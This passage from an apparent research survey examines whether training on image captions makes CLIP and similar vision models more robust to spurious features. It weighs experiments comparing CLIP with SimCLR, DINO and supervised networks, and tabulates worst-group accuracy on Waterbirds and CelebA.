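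On COCO, the probes averaged 56.0% with SimCLR and 57.5% with CLIP. COCO has five captions for each image, and drawing one at random at each step raised CLIP to 61.3%. A supervised network trained on COCO's object labels reached 47.2%. On COCO's own classification task, however, the supervised network was best with 90.6%, followed by SimCLR with 89.0% and CLIP with 88.4%.

The results on web data depended much more on the captions. Conceptual Captions takes its text from the descriptions that web pages attach to images, and its filters kept only 0.2% of the data. YFCC is unfiltered and has about 99 million Flickr photographs with the titles users gave them. The table gives the average accuracy of the linear probes.

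| Training images | SimCLR | CLIP, original captions | CLIP, changed captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 120,000 | 56.0% | 57.5% | 58.9% with five paraphrases |
| Conceptual Captions, 100,000 | 55.9% | 53.1% | 54.2% filtered; 53.7% with one model-written caption, 57.8% with five |
| Conceptual Captions, 200,000 | 55.3% | 57.0% | 58.8% with five paraphrases |
| YFCC, 100,000 | 55.5% | 34.7% | 54.8% with one model-written caption, 58.8% with five |
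| YFCC, 500,000 | 55.4% | 58.8% | 60.4% filtered; 61.8% with model-written captions |

Captions lowered accuracy when there were few of them. CLIP was less accurate than SimCLR below roughly 50,000 images on COCO, 200,000 on Conceptual Captions and 500,000 on YFCC. Above those sizes CLIP was more accurate, and SimCLR's accuracy hardly changed with the size of the dataset.

The thresholds differ partly because some datasets' captions describe their images better than others. COCO's makers told annotators to describe the important parts of the scene in at least eight words. YFCC's captions come from Flickr, where people have no reason to repeat what everybody can see in the photograph. Santurkar and colleagues used BLIP, another model trained on images and text, to score how well each caption matched its image. COCO scored highest and YFCC lowest. One COCO pair was worth about two pairs from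 Conceptual Captions or five from YFCC.

A test of whether the captions rather than the photographs were responsible used BLIP to write new captions for the same images. On 100,000 YFCC images, this raised accuracy from 34.7% to 54.8%. Five captions per image raised it to 58.8%, and ten to 59.1%. BLIP had learned from many captioned images, so its captions also brought in knowledge from outside the dataset.

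Variation in wording matters too. If one caption uses "car" and another uses "vehicle" for the same kind of object, a model needs more examples to connect them. To test this, Santurkar and colleagues built artificial captions from COCO's object labels. Captions that named every labelled object and always used the same word for it gave 59.2%, more than single human captions did. Naming only a random subset of the objects lowered this to 57.7%, and also varying the words lowered it to 56.6%. The small drop from 59.2% to 57.7% comes from a change close to lowering π in Theorem 5.4.

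They also proposed two inexpensive remedies, filtering captions and paraphrasing them. The filter in the table is a simple text classifier that keeps captions resembling COCO's, without using the images. For the paraphrases, GPT-J, an open language model, reworded each caption five times. On COCO, the paraphrases recovered 1.4 of the 3.8 points that five human captions had added. Human captions may have helped more because a paraphrase cannot include anything that the original caption left out.

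All of these figures measure transfer, meaning how useful an embedding is for new tasks, not reliance on spurious features. Better transfer does not always mean less reliance on them. For example, one of the 12 datasets, SUN397, consists of scenes, so an embedding that represents backgrounds better will score higher on it, but could also make it easier for a probe trained on Waterbirds to use the water. The study shows that the content of captions strongly affects what an encoder learns, but it does not show whether richer captions raise worst-group accuracy.

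### Descriptive captions and rare classes

A conflict group is a small part of the training data, so evidence on how captions affect rare categories is somewhat closer to the question. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, studied classes with very different numbers of images. They used ImageNet-Captions, a set of about 449,000 ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags. They combined these texts in different ways to vary the captions without changing the images. The poorest captions were standard phrases built around the class name.

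Training on richer captions raised a model's overall accuracy and weakened the correlation between its accuracy on a class and how often that class occurred in training. When the captions contained little text, the results were close to those for the standard phrases.

Even with the standard phrases, CLIP overpredicted common classes less than a supervised network did. Wen and colleagues traced this to the number of classes each model chooses among in a training step. A supervised network always chooses among all 1,000 classes, while a CLIP batch of 1,024 pairs contained only about 600 of them. When they trained the supervised network on a random selection of classes at each step, much of the difference disappeared. Using about 100 classes at a time worked best.

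This advantage probably does not carry over to spurious features. Leaving out common classes helps a rare class compete with them, but it does not change the mix of backgrounds within a class, so 95% of the waterbirds in a batch would still be on water. The effect of richer captions is more relevant, but here too Wen and colleagues measured how models treat rare classes, not rare combinations of class and background.

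### Rewritten captions and robustness

Models can now write long, accurate captions, so one could test the theory directly by rewriting a training set's captions and comparing worst-group accuracy after training on each version. Recent work comes close to this test but doesn't isolate a spurious feature. *MultiModal Fine-tuning with Synthetic Captions* (2026) uses model-written captions to adapt an already trained model, and attributes better results on shifted data to the captions' richer content. Two of its three shifted test sets, CIFAR10-C and CIFAR100-C, consist of small images with computer-generated distortions. The third, CIFAR10.1, is a natural shift because its images were newly collected.

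*AspectCLIP* (2026) changes the training objective to account for one image having many valid descriptions, and leaves the captions as they are. It reports higher accuracy than earlier methods on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. A gain on sketches may mean that the model relies less on backgrounds or, equally, that it recognises outlines better.

### What people leave out

The theory treats the omission of details as random. In practice, people say what is relevant and informative and leave out what is obvious, as the philosopher Paul Grice described in 1975. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, looked for signs of these habits in several models' training captions. They searched for words that indicate position, number, negation or time, then checked samples of 100 by hand to estimate how often such words described something visible in the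 image.

| Captions | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (web) | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO (annotators) | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |

Language models wrote part of the training text for LLaVA-1.5, so Kamath and colleagues conclude that model-written captions have the same kind of gaps. More data did not close the gaps in models' abilities, but better instructions did change the captions. Annotators describing the same COCO images mentioned number and position two to three times as often when they followed instructions from newer datasets instead of COCO's own.

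These habits are a problem for the tree example, which requires captions that mention a bare tree behind a wolf. People describing a wolf seldom mention the trees, and they are even less likely to mention that the trees have no leaves, although the single word "bare" would be enough. COCO's instructions make such captions less likely still, because they called for only the important parts of the scene.

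The same habits may help with variation in the core feature. People comment on what is unusual, which is why "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana". Unusual cases also account for most of the variance. Suppose captions describe only the animals that differ from the class average by more than one standard deviation. These are 32% of the animals and account for 80% of the variance. With the values from the first table, accuracy on the conflict groups is then about 67%, compared with 60% if captions describe a random 32%.

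It might even help if captions leave out the background. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, model an image as the product of describable variables, such as shape and colour, and noise that no text describes. A caption omits some of the variables and gets others wrong. They prove that, under ideal training, the embedding depends only on the variables that captions include and get right, even if other variables are correlated with these. If captions never mention the background, the embedding contains no information about it beyond what the mentioned features imply. This would improve results on Waterbirds but make scenes harder to recognise.

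This seems to contradict Xue and colleagues' model, in which the background keeps its weight of 2p − 1 even if no caption mentions it. The disagreement comes largely from different assumptions about images. Cai and colleagues assume that an image determines every variable exactly, so the grass adds nothing once an encoder reads the animal's shape correctly. Xue and colleagues assume that the core feature predicts the class imperfectly, so the grass helps to predict the word "cow". A clear photograph of a cow probably contains enough information to identify the animal, which favours Cai and colleagues' assumption. But a network still has to learn to use that information, and their proof covers only the result of perfect training on a simplified loss, whose minimum may differ from CLIP's.

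## Comparisons that hold the images fixed

The dispute over captions began with a result in OpenAI's 2021 paper on CLIP. OpenAI's researchers tested zero-shot CLIP models on seven natural shifts: the five ImageNet variants introduced earlier and two sets of video frames. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet makes five times as many mistakes on these sets as on ImageNet's validation images. Zero-shot CLIP models had much higher effective robustness and reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. Fang and colleagues reported that CLIP's accuracy drops by 6 points on ImageNetV2, while that of most ImageNet models drops by 12.

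CLIP differed from those models in its images, captions, loss and training set size. OpenAI's researchers said their result did not show which of these differences was responsible. They also pointed out that a zero-shot model has had no chance to learn patterns specific to ImageNet, although it can still use spurious features that its web data and the test images share.

The obvious way to isolate the effect of captions is to train on the same images with and without them. Studies that do this have mostly found little difference under natural distribution shifts, but they rarely measured worst-group accuracy, and several of their comparisons removed less of the captions' influence than they appear to.

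### ImageNet photographs with their Flickr captions

Fang and colleagues built ImageNet-Captions, the dataset that Wen and colleagues later used to study rare classes. Many ImageNet photographs come from Flickr, and a 2011 release of ImageNet lists the web addresses of 14.2 million images. Fang and colleagues kept only the Flickr images from the standard 1,000 classes, which left 642,147. They then removed images outside the standard training set and those with profane text. Each of the remaining 463,622 photographs has a class label and the title, description and tags that its owner wrote.

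This text contains the class name for 94% of the photographs. The median caption has 17 words, and some captions also mention a likely spurious feature. For example, one photograph labelled "drake" has the title "Reflected Duck" and the tags "lake", "water" and "bird".

They trained two ResNet-50 image networks, one with the captions and CLIP's loss and the other with the class labels. Because effective robustness compares models at equal ordinary accuracy, they also trained on smaller, class-balanced subsets of the data. The table gives some of the accuracies.

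| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of the images | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Captions, all images | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Labels, 40% of the images | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Captions, all images, CLIP's text encoder | 38.3% | 30.2% | 15.5% | 5.0% | 11.6% |
| Labels, 60% of the images | 41.2% | 33.0% | 16.7% | 7.2% | 11.2% |
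| Labels, all images | 48.7% | 40.0% | 21.6% | 10.8% | 15.8% |
| Phrases with the class name, all images | 50.5% | 39.6% | 17.4% | 7.5% | 13.9% |

Fang and colleagues concluded that caption-trained and label-trained models roughly follow the same line, far below the line for OpenAI's CLIP. The table supports this for ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R, but on sketches the caption-trained model did worse than a label-trained model that had lower ImageNet accuracy.

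The exception is ObjectNet, where caption-trained models scored 9.1% and 11.6%, against 7.9% and 11.2% for label-trained models that were more accurate on ImageNet. ObjectNet has random backgrounds, so one would expect captions to help there if they make a model rely less on backgrounds. The advantage also disappears when phrases such as "a photo of a duck" replace the captions, which fits the idea that caption richness matters. But I would treat this result as a hint, because the differences are small, the accuracies are very low, ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and rotation, and there is no measure of how much results vary between training runs.

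The fourth row of the table reports a test of whether CLIP's robustness comes from what its text encoder learned from 400 million pairs. Fang and colleagues kept that text encoder fixed and trained a new image encoder to match it on ImageNet-Captions. This raised ImageNet accuracy from 31.5% to 38.3% but added no effective robustness. The new image encoder was still trained only on ImageNet photographs, so the experiment does not show what captions contribute when the images are as varied as CLIP's.

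The dataset also puts captions at a disadvantage. Santurkar and colleagues found that training on Flickr captions did not overtake image-only training until about 500,000 images, slightly more than ImageNet-Captions has. When trained on all of ImageNet-Captions, the caption-trained model was 17 points less accurate on ImageNet than the label-trained one. The experiment therefore shows that adding captions to a set of photographs does not automatically produce CLIP's robustness, but it is weaker evidence about larger datasets or more descriptive captions.

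### Labels taken from captions

Fang and colleagues then ran the reverse experiment, in which they started with web images on which CLIP training does give high effective robustness and removed most of the accompanying text. They used YFCC-15M, which has 14.8 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. They compared their results with a CLIP model that other researchers had trained on all of these pairs.

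Their alternative started from a SimCLR model trained on the same images without text. To obtain labels for a classifier, they searched each title and description for the names of ImageNet classes and their synonyms. For example, a caption that mentions the ruins of a church gives the label "church". They kept only the 1.7 million images (11.4%) whose text contained exactly one class name. Then they fine-tuned the SimCLR model with a single pass over these images and labels.

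| Model | ImageNet | Average under natural shift | Second as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% | 52.5% |
| SimCLR, then classification | 35.7% | 18.8% | 52.7% |

The two models had similar effective robustness, and both had more than ImageNet models. Fang and colleagues inferred that the more varied images cause the robustness and that captions help only indirectly, by letting researchers train on such images without consistent labels.

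The image-only stage was important, since a network trained from scratch on the 1.7 million labelled images reached at most 5.7% accuracy on ImageNet. It was also important to balance the classes, which ranged in size from one image to 280,351. In one comparison, sampling the classes equally raised accuracy from 15.0% to 32.1%.

The second model still depended on captions, because all its labels came from them. The experiment removed everything in a caption except one class name. The labels did not distinguish one duck from another, and the filter discarded captions that named two ImageNet classes, such as an animal and the object next to it. According to Xue and colleagues' theory, these kinds of detail should help. The classifier matched CLIP's robustness without them, which is fairly good evidence that the extra detail in Flickr captions contributes little under natural shifts. More descriptive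 captions might contribute more.

Fang and colleagues also tested the effects of the training loss and the wording of class descriptions. The image-only methods SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV gave little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet, so contrasting images alone is not enough to produce it. In over a hundred tests with OpenAI's CLIP, they varied the class names and the phrases around them, sometimes inserting random words. Some versions increased effective robustness, but only by lowering ordinary accuracy. Mixing CLIP's predictions with those of a random classifier had the same effect.

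### What counts as ordinary accuracy

Comparing models trained on different images can also inflate effective robustness, because the baseline comes from models trained on ImageNet. These models have an advantage on ImageNet's own test images that doesn't carry over to other test sets. A model trained on Flickr or web images lacks this advantage, so its ImageNet accuracy is lower for a given accuracy under shift. This puts it above the baseline even if it recognises objects in sketches no better than an ImageNet model does.

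For example, suppose an ImageNet model and a web model both get 50% on a shifted set. The ImageNet model gets 75% on ImageNet, with 5 of those points coming from patterns specific to that dataset, and the web model gets 70%. If the baseline for a model with 70% on ImageNet is 44% on the shifted set, the web model has an effective robustness of 6 points, even though it is no more accurate than the ImageNet model on the shifted images.

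This would help the two YFCC models equally, so it does not affect the comparison between them. But the conclusion about varied images rests partly on the larger contrast between YFCC and ImageNet, and some of that contrast may come from not having trained on ImageNet rather than from having trained on more varied pictures. CLIP's advantage is so large that this effect is unlikely to explain all of it.

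None of these experiments used a group-shift benchmark, and two models with the same average accuracy under natural shifts can still differ in how much they rely on backgrounds.

### Copies and variety in the training images

If CLIP's robustness comes from its training images, the explanation may be trivial. The web contains sketches and paintings, so CLIP may have seen the test images, or very similar ones, during training. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), using LAION-400M, an open collection of web images with captions.

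LAION-400M contains near duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contains near duplicates of only 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches that had duplicates in its training data, compared with 35% of those with no similar image there. ImageNet's training set does have more near duplicates of ImageNet's own test images, 2.67% compared with 0.14% for LAION. This overlap accounts for a small part of the advantage that ImageNet models have on their own test set.

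To remove the influence of similar images, they used the embeddings of an existing CLIP model, with the cosine s(t, x) as the similarity between test image t and training image x. They deleted a LAION image x if, for any test image t,

s(t, x) > max over ImageNet training images x′ of s(t, x′).

If the ImageNet image most similar to a test sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.6 to it, every LAION image with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch is removed, whether it is a copy or just another drawing of a violin. Repeating this for every test image leaves LAION with no image closer to a test image than the closest one in ImageNet.

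Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP on such reduced sets, starting from a version of LAION with 199 million images. Accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall, so training images similar to the test images explain only a small part of CLIP's performance. However, the deletion works image by image. A pencil drawing of a teapot may differ enough from the test sketch of a violin to be kept, so the reduced set can still contain many drawings from which a model learns what drawings look like. The experiment therefore leaves open how much the variety of styles contributes.

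*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) examines the effect of domain variety using training sets that combine domains and classes in controlled ways. A domain is a type of image, such as photographs or sketches. CLIP needed a variety of domains in training to recognise objects in a domain it had never seen. It also needed this variety to recognise new combinations, in which it had seen the domain and the class but never the two together. CLIP sometimes did worse on these combinations than on an entirely new domain.

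That last result matters for spurious features, because a waterbird on land is also an unusual combination of two familiar things. Variety may help with conflict groups by weakening the spurious correlation in the training data. If a collection shows ducks on lawns, in kitchens and in cartoons, water predicts "duck" less reliably, and a model gains less by using it. This would help a model whether it was trained with labels or captions. But a large collection can be varied overall and still show a particular class almost always against the same background.

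### The reply from Xue and colleagues

Xue and colleagues dispute the conclusion that only the images matter. Their theorems compare caption-trained and supervised linear models on the same training distribution, so the difference in robustness must come from the loss and the captions. Higher accuracy on ordinary test data doesn't explain the difference either, since supervised training is slightly more accurate in their model with two classes and both methods reach 100% in their model with many classes.

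Xue and colleagues' experiments on photographs are less decisive. Besides replacing captions with labels, they compared caption training with supervised training on COCO and Conceptual Captions, measuring average accuracy on six ImageNet test sets. The caption-trained models were more robust, meaning that they were more accurate under shift for a given ordinary accuracy. But their ordinary accuracy was lower, so the two kinds of model ended up about equally accurate under shift. On Conceptual Captions, they also tried SimCLR and a contrastive method that uses labels, each with a linear classifier on top. Both were about as robust as supervised training and less robust than caption training.

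All of these comparisons used the small networks described earlier, on top of CLIP's frozen image encoder, so even the "image-only" model started from an embedding that captions had shaped. They therefore can't show what made that embedding robust, which is the question Fang and colleagues studied.

One experiment did train the encoders from scratch, on a quarter, half, three quarters and all of COCO. Xue and colleagues changed CLIP's loss so that it no longer contrasted an image with the captions of other images in the same class. In the earlier batch of two cows and a dog, the changed loss contrasts the image of the brown cow only with the caption about the dog. An encoder that detects only grass or sand then has a loss close to zero, compared with 0.46 under the ordinary loss, so learning what the cows look like would barely lower it further.

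The models trained with this changed loss were less robust, as the theory predicts. Both versions used the same images and captions, so this result is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than the tests on frozen encoders. It shows that contrasts within a class help when the captions are as descriptive as COCO's, but the experiment compares two ways of using captions rather than captions with labels.

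In the other part of their reply, Xue and colleagues argue that SimCLR should learn features much like CLIP's, because it also contrasts images within a class. But SimCLR needs a linear probe, which picks up the spurious feature from its labels like any other supervised model. On this account, captions help in large part because they make a zero-shot classifier possible.

The YFCC result is difficult to reconcile with this. SimCLR pre-training on the same images, followed by training on labels, produced a model as robust as zero-shot CLIP. Perhaps Flickr captions are too uninformative for the advantage to appear, or average accuracy on natural shifts doesn't reflect it. But the theory doesn't specify in advance how informative real captions have to be, which makes a null result too easy to explain away.

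### CLIP and DINO on the same web images

The comparison by Liu and colleagues avoids two of the earlier weaknesses. They trained CLIP and DINO from scratch on 10 million images, about 20 times as many as in ImageNet-Captions. Both models had the same architecture and were trained for 20 passes over the data. DINO was trained without text. The table gives linear-probe accuracies for these models and for the official ones, which were trained on different data.

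| Test | CLIP, same images | DINO, same images | Official CLIP | Official DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% | 79.5% | 76.1% |
| ImageNetV2 | 53.0% | 53.5% | 68.9% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR10 | 90.7% | 92.1% | 93.4% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR10.1 | 82.8% | 86.0% | 87.3% | 84.7% |
| Car models (Stanford Cars) | 74.7% | 54.1% | 80.8% | 61.2% |
| Bird species (CUB) | 52.3% | 43.0% | 74.9% | 71.0% |

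CLIP lost 12.8 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, and DINO lost 12.9. CLIP lost 7.9 points and DINO lost 6.1 from CIFAR10 to CIFAR10.1, a newly collected version of the same test. Liu and colleagues consider these results consistent with Fang and colleagues' conclusion that captions do not improve robustness.

In the comparison of embeddings described earlier, DINO was more responsive than CLIP to colour and visual style, which are often spurious features. DINO might therefore lose more accuracy under shift, but ImageNetV2 is a weak test of this. It was collected in the same way as ImageNet, so its images probably have much the same colours, styles and backgrounds, and a model could rely heavily on these and still do well. ObjectNet, ImageNet-Sketch or Waterbirds would be more demanding.

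The use of linear probes is a bigger limitation. The official CLIP and DINO models both lost 10.6 points on ImageNetV2 in this comparison, whereas zero-shot CLIP models lose only about 6. Fitting a probe to ImageNet labels therefore seems to hide much of the robustness that started the dispute. Captions may still improve a zero-shot classifier even though CLIP and DINO tie when probed. Xue and colleagues would predict this tie, since they argue that any classifier fitted to labels loses the benefit.

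A fairer test would compare zero-shot CLIP with a classifier trained on DINO's embedding, since DINO has no text encoder. The classifier's labels could come from searching the captions of the same 10 million images for class names, as in the YFCC experiment. Neither model would then use ImageNet's labels.

CLIP, which learns from captions, was clearly better at fine distinctions, by 20.6 points for car models and 9.3 points for bird species. The birds in Waterbirds come from the same collection as those in the species test, so a linear classifier can get more information about them from CLIP's embedding. That could help a probe rely on the bird instead of the background. However, telling seabirds from woodland birds takes much less detail than telling species apart, and the embedding may also make the background easier to detect.

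The effect of captions might also change with far more data. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models and versions of DINOv2, DINO's successor, on the same two billion web images. The models had one to seven billion parameters. They compared the models by attaching each frozen image encoder to a language model and testing the pair on 16 visual question-answering benchmarks, which covered general questions, knowledge, text and charts, and visual detail.

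CLIP's scores largely stopped improving above three billion parameters, while the image-only models kept improving and had the higher average at five billion and above. CLIP kept an advantage on text and charts, but the largest image-only model closed that gap when it was shown eight billion images instead of two billion. On ImageNet with a linear probe, segmentation and depth estimation, the image-only models also did better than a CLIP model trained on the same kind of data.

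So an encoder can learn about object types and even written text without captions, given enough images and a large enough network. This undermines the claim that good visual features require language. The images also have to be varied. When Fan and colleagues trained DINOv2 on ImageNet alone, it did worse on every measure, and larger models were no better than small ones. But these tasks measure general ability, and a model can answer questions about photographs well while using backgrounds as a clue, because in most photographs the background fits the object. The results therefore don't show whether image-only models rely more on spurious features than models trained with captions.

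### Adding a language model without captions

Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, did measure accuracy on conflict groups, but their training images had no captions. They instead trained small image networks on ordinary class labels with help from a frozen language model.

One version, explicit guidance, uses a written description of each class. For a batch of N images, the method computes how similar each pair of images is in the network's embedding, which gives a matrix S_v. A second matrix, S_l, contains the similarities between the descriptions of the images' classes. Training then minimises

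L = L_class + (λ/N²) ‖S_v − S_l‖²,

where L_class is the usual classification loss and λ sets the weight of the added term. Images should thus be as similar to each other as their class descriptions are.

The other version, implicit guidance, places the frozen layers of a small language model between the image network and the classifier, and uses no descriptions. Trainable layers before and after the language model convert the vectors. The language model receives each image's embedding as if it were a single word.

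Gowda and colleagues tested both on Waterbirds and on a skewed version of CelebA. In this version, the task is to recognise gender, and the spurious feature is hair colour, which is the reverse of the usual CelebA task. Nearly all blond people in the training data are women, and most others are men.

| Group | Labels only | Explicit guidance | Implicit guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 95.3% | 96.9% | 96.7% |
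| Landbird on water | 40.8% | 47.6% | 46.1% |
| Waterbird on water | 77.0% | 83.5% | 86.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |
| Man, not blond | 94.7% | 96.3% | 97.9% |
| Woman, blond | 92.2% | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| Man, blond | 56.4% | 68.3% | 69.8% |
| Woman, not blond | 27.7% | 47.7% | 53.8% |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 12.5% to 20.2% on Waterbirds and from 27.7% to 53.8% on CelebA. The Waterbirds result is still very poor. Random guessing would give 50% on waterbirds on land, and Sagawa and colleagues' larger network reached a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% with ordinary training.

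The gain on Waterbirds is also weak evidence that the network relies less on backgrounds. With implicit guidance, accuracy on waterbirds rose by 7.6 points on land and 9.9 points on water, so the gap between the two backgrounds, the more direct sign that a model uses them, grew from 64.4 to 66.7 points. The network became better at recognising waterbirds, or more likely to predict them, without depending less on the water. For landbirds, the gap fell slightly, from 54.5 to 50.6 points.

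The CelebA result is more convincing, because here the network did come to rely less on hair colour. The difference between blond and other women fell from 64.5 to 43.0 points, and the corresponding difference for men fell from 38.3 to 28.1.

To find out whether knowledge of language caused this, Gowda and colleagues disabled parts of the method and measured overall accuracy on the CelebA test, where ordinary training reached 61.3%.

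| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Explicit guidance | 72.1% |
| Class names instead of descriptions | 70.0% |
| Wrong descriptions | 68.9% |
| Language model with random weights | 67.3% |
| Implicit guidance | 75.9% |
| Language model's weights shuffled | 70.9% |
| Language model's layers with random weights | 57.4% |
| Added trainable layers only | 62.3% |

They conclude that the gains from explicit guidance come from the meaning of the descriptions. That seems too strong for CelebA, where wrong descriptions still produced 7.6 of the 10.8 points gained, so most of the improvement did not depend on what the text said. Shuffling the language model's weights within each layer, which destroys what it has learned, still left 9.7 of the 14.6 points gained from implicit guidance. The remaining 3.2 and 4.9 points may well come from language.

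The formula for explicit guidance may explain why the text matters so little here. With two classes, the descriptions supply only one number, the similarity between the text for men and the text for women, and swapping the two descriptions would not change it. The network can't learn from this number that hair is irrelevant. But the added term pulls all images of the same class together regardless of the descriptions, so it moves the embedding of a dark-haired woman closer to those of blond women. This alone could reduce reliance on hair colour.

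According to Xue and colleagues, captions help because they force a model to tell images of the same class apart. Explicit guidance does nearly the opposite, since it rewards the model for treating those images as identical. Both methods in this study add at most one text per class. In their theory, this reduces captions to labels, which should give the smallest benefit. Testing captions on these groups would require a separate description of each bird or face, and a second network trained on the same images without those descriptions.

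## Results on group-shift benchmarks

Most studies that compare captions with other kinds of training measure average accuracy under natural shifts, which can hide poor results on the conflict groups. In *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, Zhang and Ré (2022) measured accuracy by group for eleven pre-trained models, used as zero-shot classifiers on nine benchmarks. Worst-group accuracy was clearly lower than average accuracy on seven of the benchmarks. CLIP did badly on the worst group in Waterbirds but much better on the worst group in CelebA.

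### Zero-shot results

Papers that propose fixes for CLIP usually report the unmodified model as a baseline. The first table takes these baselines from Zhang and Ré, *PerceptionCLIP* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) and *A²* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026). ResNets and vision transformers (ViTs) are two types of image network. B and L are sizes of ViT, and the number after the slash is the width in pixels of the patches the network divides an image into. CLOOB is a variant of CLIP with a different loss, and OpenCLIP is an open re-creation of CLIP trained on LAION images.

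| Waterbirds, zero-shot | Tested by | Average | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Zhang and Ré | 92.2% | 36.6% | 55.6 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | An and colleagues | 90.5% | 16.1% | 74.4 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | Zhang and Ré | 90.0% | 33.6% | 56.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Zhang and Ré | 88.8% | 47.0% | 41.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | An and colleagues | 87.3% | 47.3% | 40.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Zhang and Ré | 88.1% | 34.0% | 54.1 |
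| CLIP ViT-B/16 | An and colleagues | 87.3% | 26.8% | 60.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Zhang and Ré | 87.3% | 25.7% | 61.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | An and colleagues | 90.6% | 44.6% | 45.9 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | Rammohan and colleagues | 73.5% | 46.9% | 26.6 |
| CLOOB ResNet-50 | Zhang and Ré | 60.4% | 41.6% | 18.8 |
| CLOOB ResNet-50x4 | Zhang and Ré | 51.1% | 24.1% | 27.0 |

The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on the skewed Waterbirds images reached 60.0% accuracy on its worst group. Every model in the table scores lower, although none was trained on those images. Larger models do not reliably do better. ViT-L/14 has the lowest worst-group accuracy of the CLIP models in one study and the second highest in the other.

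On CelebA, the zero-shot models do better than the supervised network, which reached 41.1% on its worst group.

| CelebA, zero-shot | Tested by | Average | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Zhang and Ré | 81.9% | 74.0% | 7.9 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | An and colleagues | 81.1% | 73.9% | 7.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | An and colleagues | 80.7% | 75.8% | 4.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | An and colleagues | 75.2% | 62.0% | 13.2 |
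| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Zhang and Ré | 71.9% | 62.1% | 9.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | An and colleagues | 87.0% | 77.4% | 9.6 |

Other caption-trained models also have a larger gap between average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds than on CelebA. Zero-shot ALIGN has a worst-group accuracy of 50.3% on Waterbirds (72.0% on average) and 77.2% on CelebA (81.8% on average). AltCLIP, which uses a different text encoder from CLIP, has a worst-group accuracy of 35.8% on Waterbirds (90.1% on average) and 79.7% on CelebA (82.3% on average).

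A model can have a small gap and still be inaccurate. CLOOB has the smallest gap on Waterbirds, but its average accuracy is 60.4% on a two-class task. A classifier that always answered "landbird" would score about 77% if the groups were weighted by their training proportions. *SAGE* (2025), whose models include CLIP, ALIGN and AltCLIP, therefore also reports the harmonic mean of average and worst-group accuracy, which is low if either of them is low. By this measure, CLOOB's ResNet-50 scores lower than CLIP's (49.3% versus 52.4%), although CLIP's gap is three times as large.

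### Why the figures for one model differ

Published results for the same model can differ by 20 points, as they do for CLIP's ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. One reason is the wording of the class descriptions. An and colleagues used "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird". Zhang and Ré tried several phrasings and chose "This is a picture of a" followed by the class name, because it had the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images. Selecting a phrasing this way requires group labels, so their figures are probably a little better than a user without such labels could expect.

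The two studies also seem to have used different images. An and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 16.07%, 26.79% and 44.64% for ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. These equal 9, 15 and 25 out of 56, and the training set has 56 waterbirds on land. Their figure for ViT-B/32, 47.28%, is 87 out of 184, which matches the training set's 184 landbirds on water. They therefore appear to have measured accuracy on the training images. This gives CLIP no unfair advantage, since they did not train CLIP on those images, but with only 56 images the standard error is 5 to 7 points. It is about 2 points on the test set, which has more than 600 waterbirds on land.

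Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 20-point difference between the two studies for ResNet-50. The difference for ViT-L/14 is almost as large but in the opposite direction, so neither study's method consistently produces higher scores. Ten-point differences between CLIP models on Waterbirds should carry little weight unless one study tested both models the same way.

The average accuracies in the table were probably not all calculated the same way. Zhang and Ré report an average of 93.5% for a trained classifier with 7.9% accuracy on its worst group, waterbirds on land. That group makes up about 11% of the test images, so a plain average over the test images could not exceed 90%. Zhang and Ré must have weighted the groups by their share of the training set, as Sagawa and colleagues did. The 73.5% that Rammohan and colleagues give for OpenCLIP is probably a plain average, so it is not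 comparable with the other averages.

Models with the same architecture can behave differently if their training data differ. Rammohan and colleagues identified which part of each Waterbirds image gets the most attention in the network's last layer. This point was inside a box drawn around the bird in 81.5% of images for OpenCLIP, but in only 17.2% for OpenAI's model of the same architecture. A paper that reports results for "CLIP ViT-L/14" without saying which version it used therefore omits important information.

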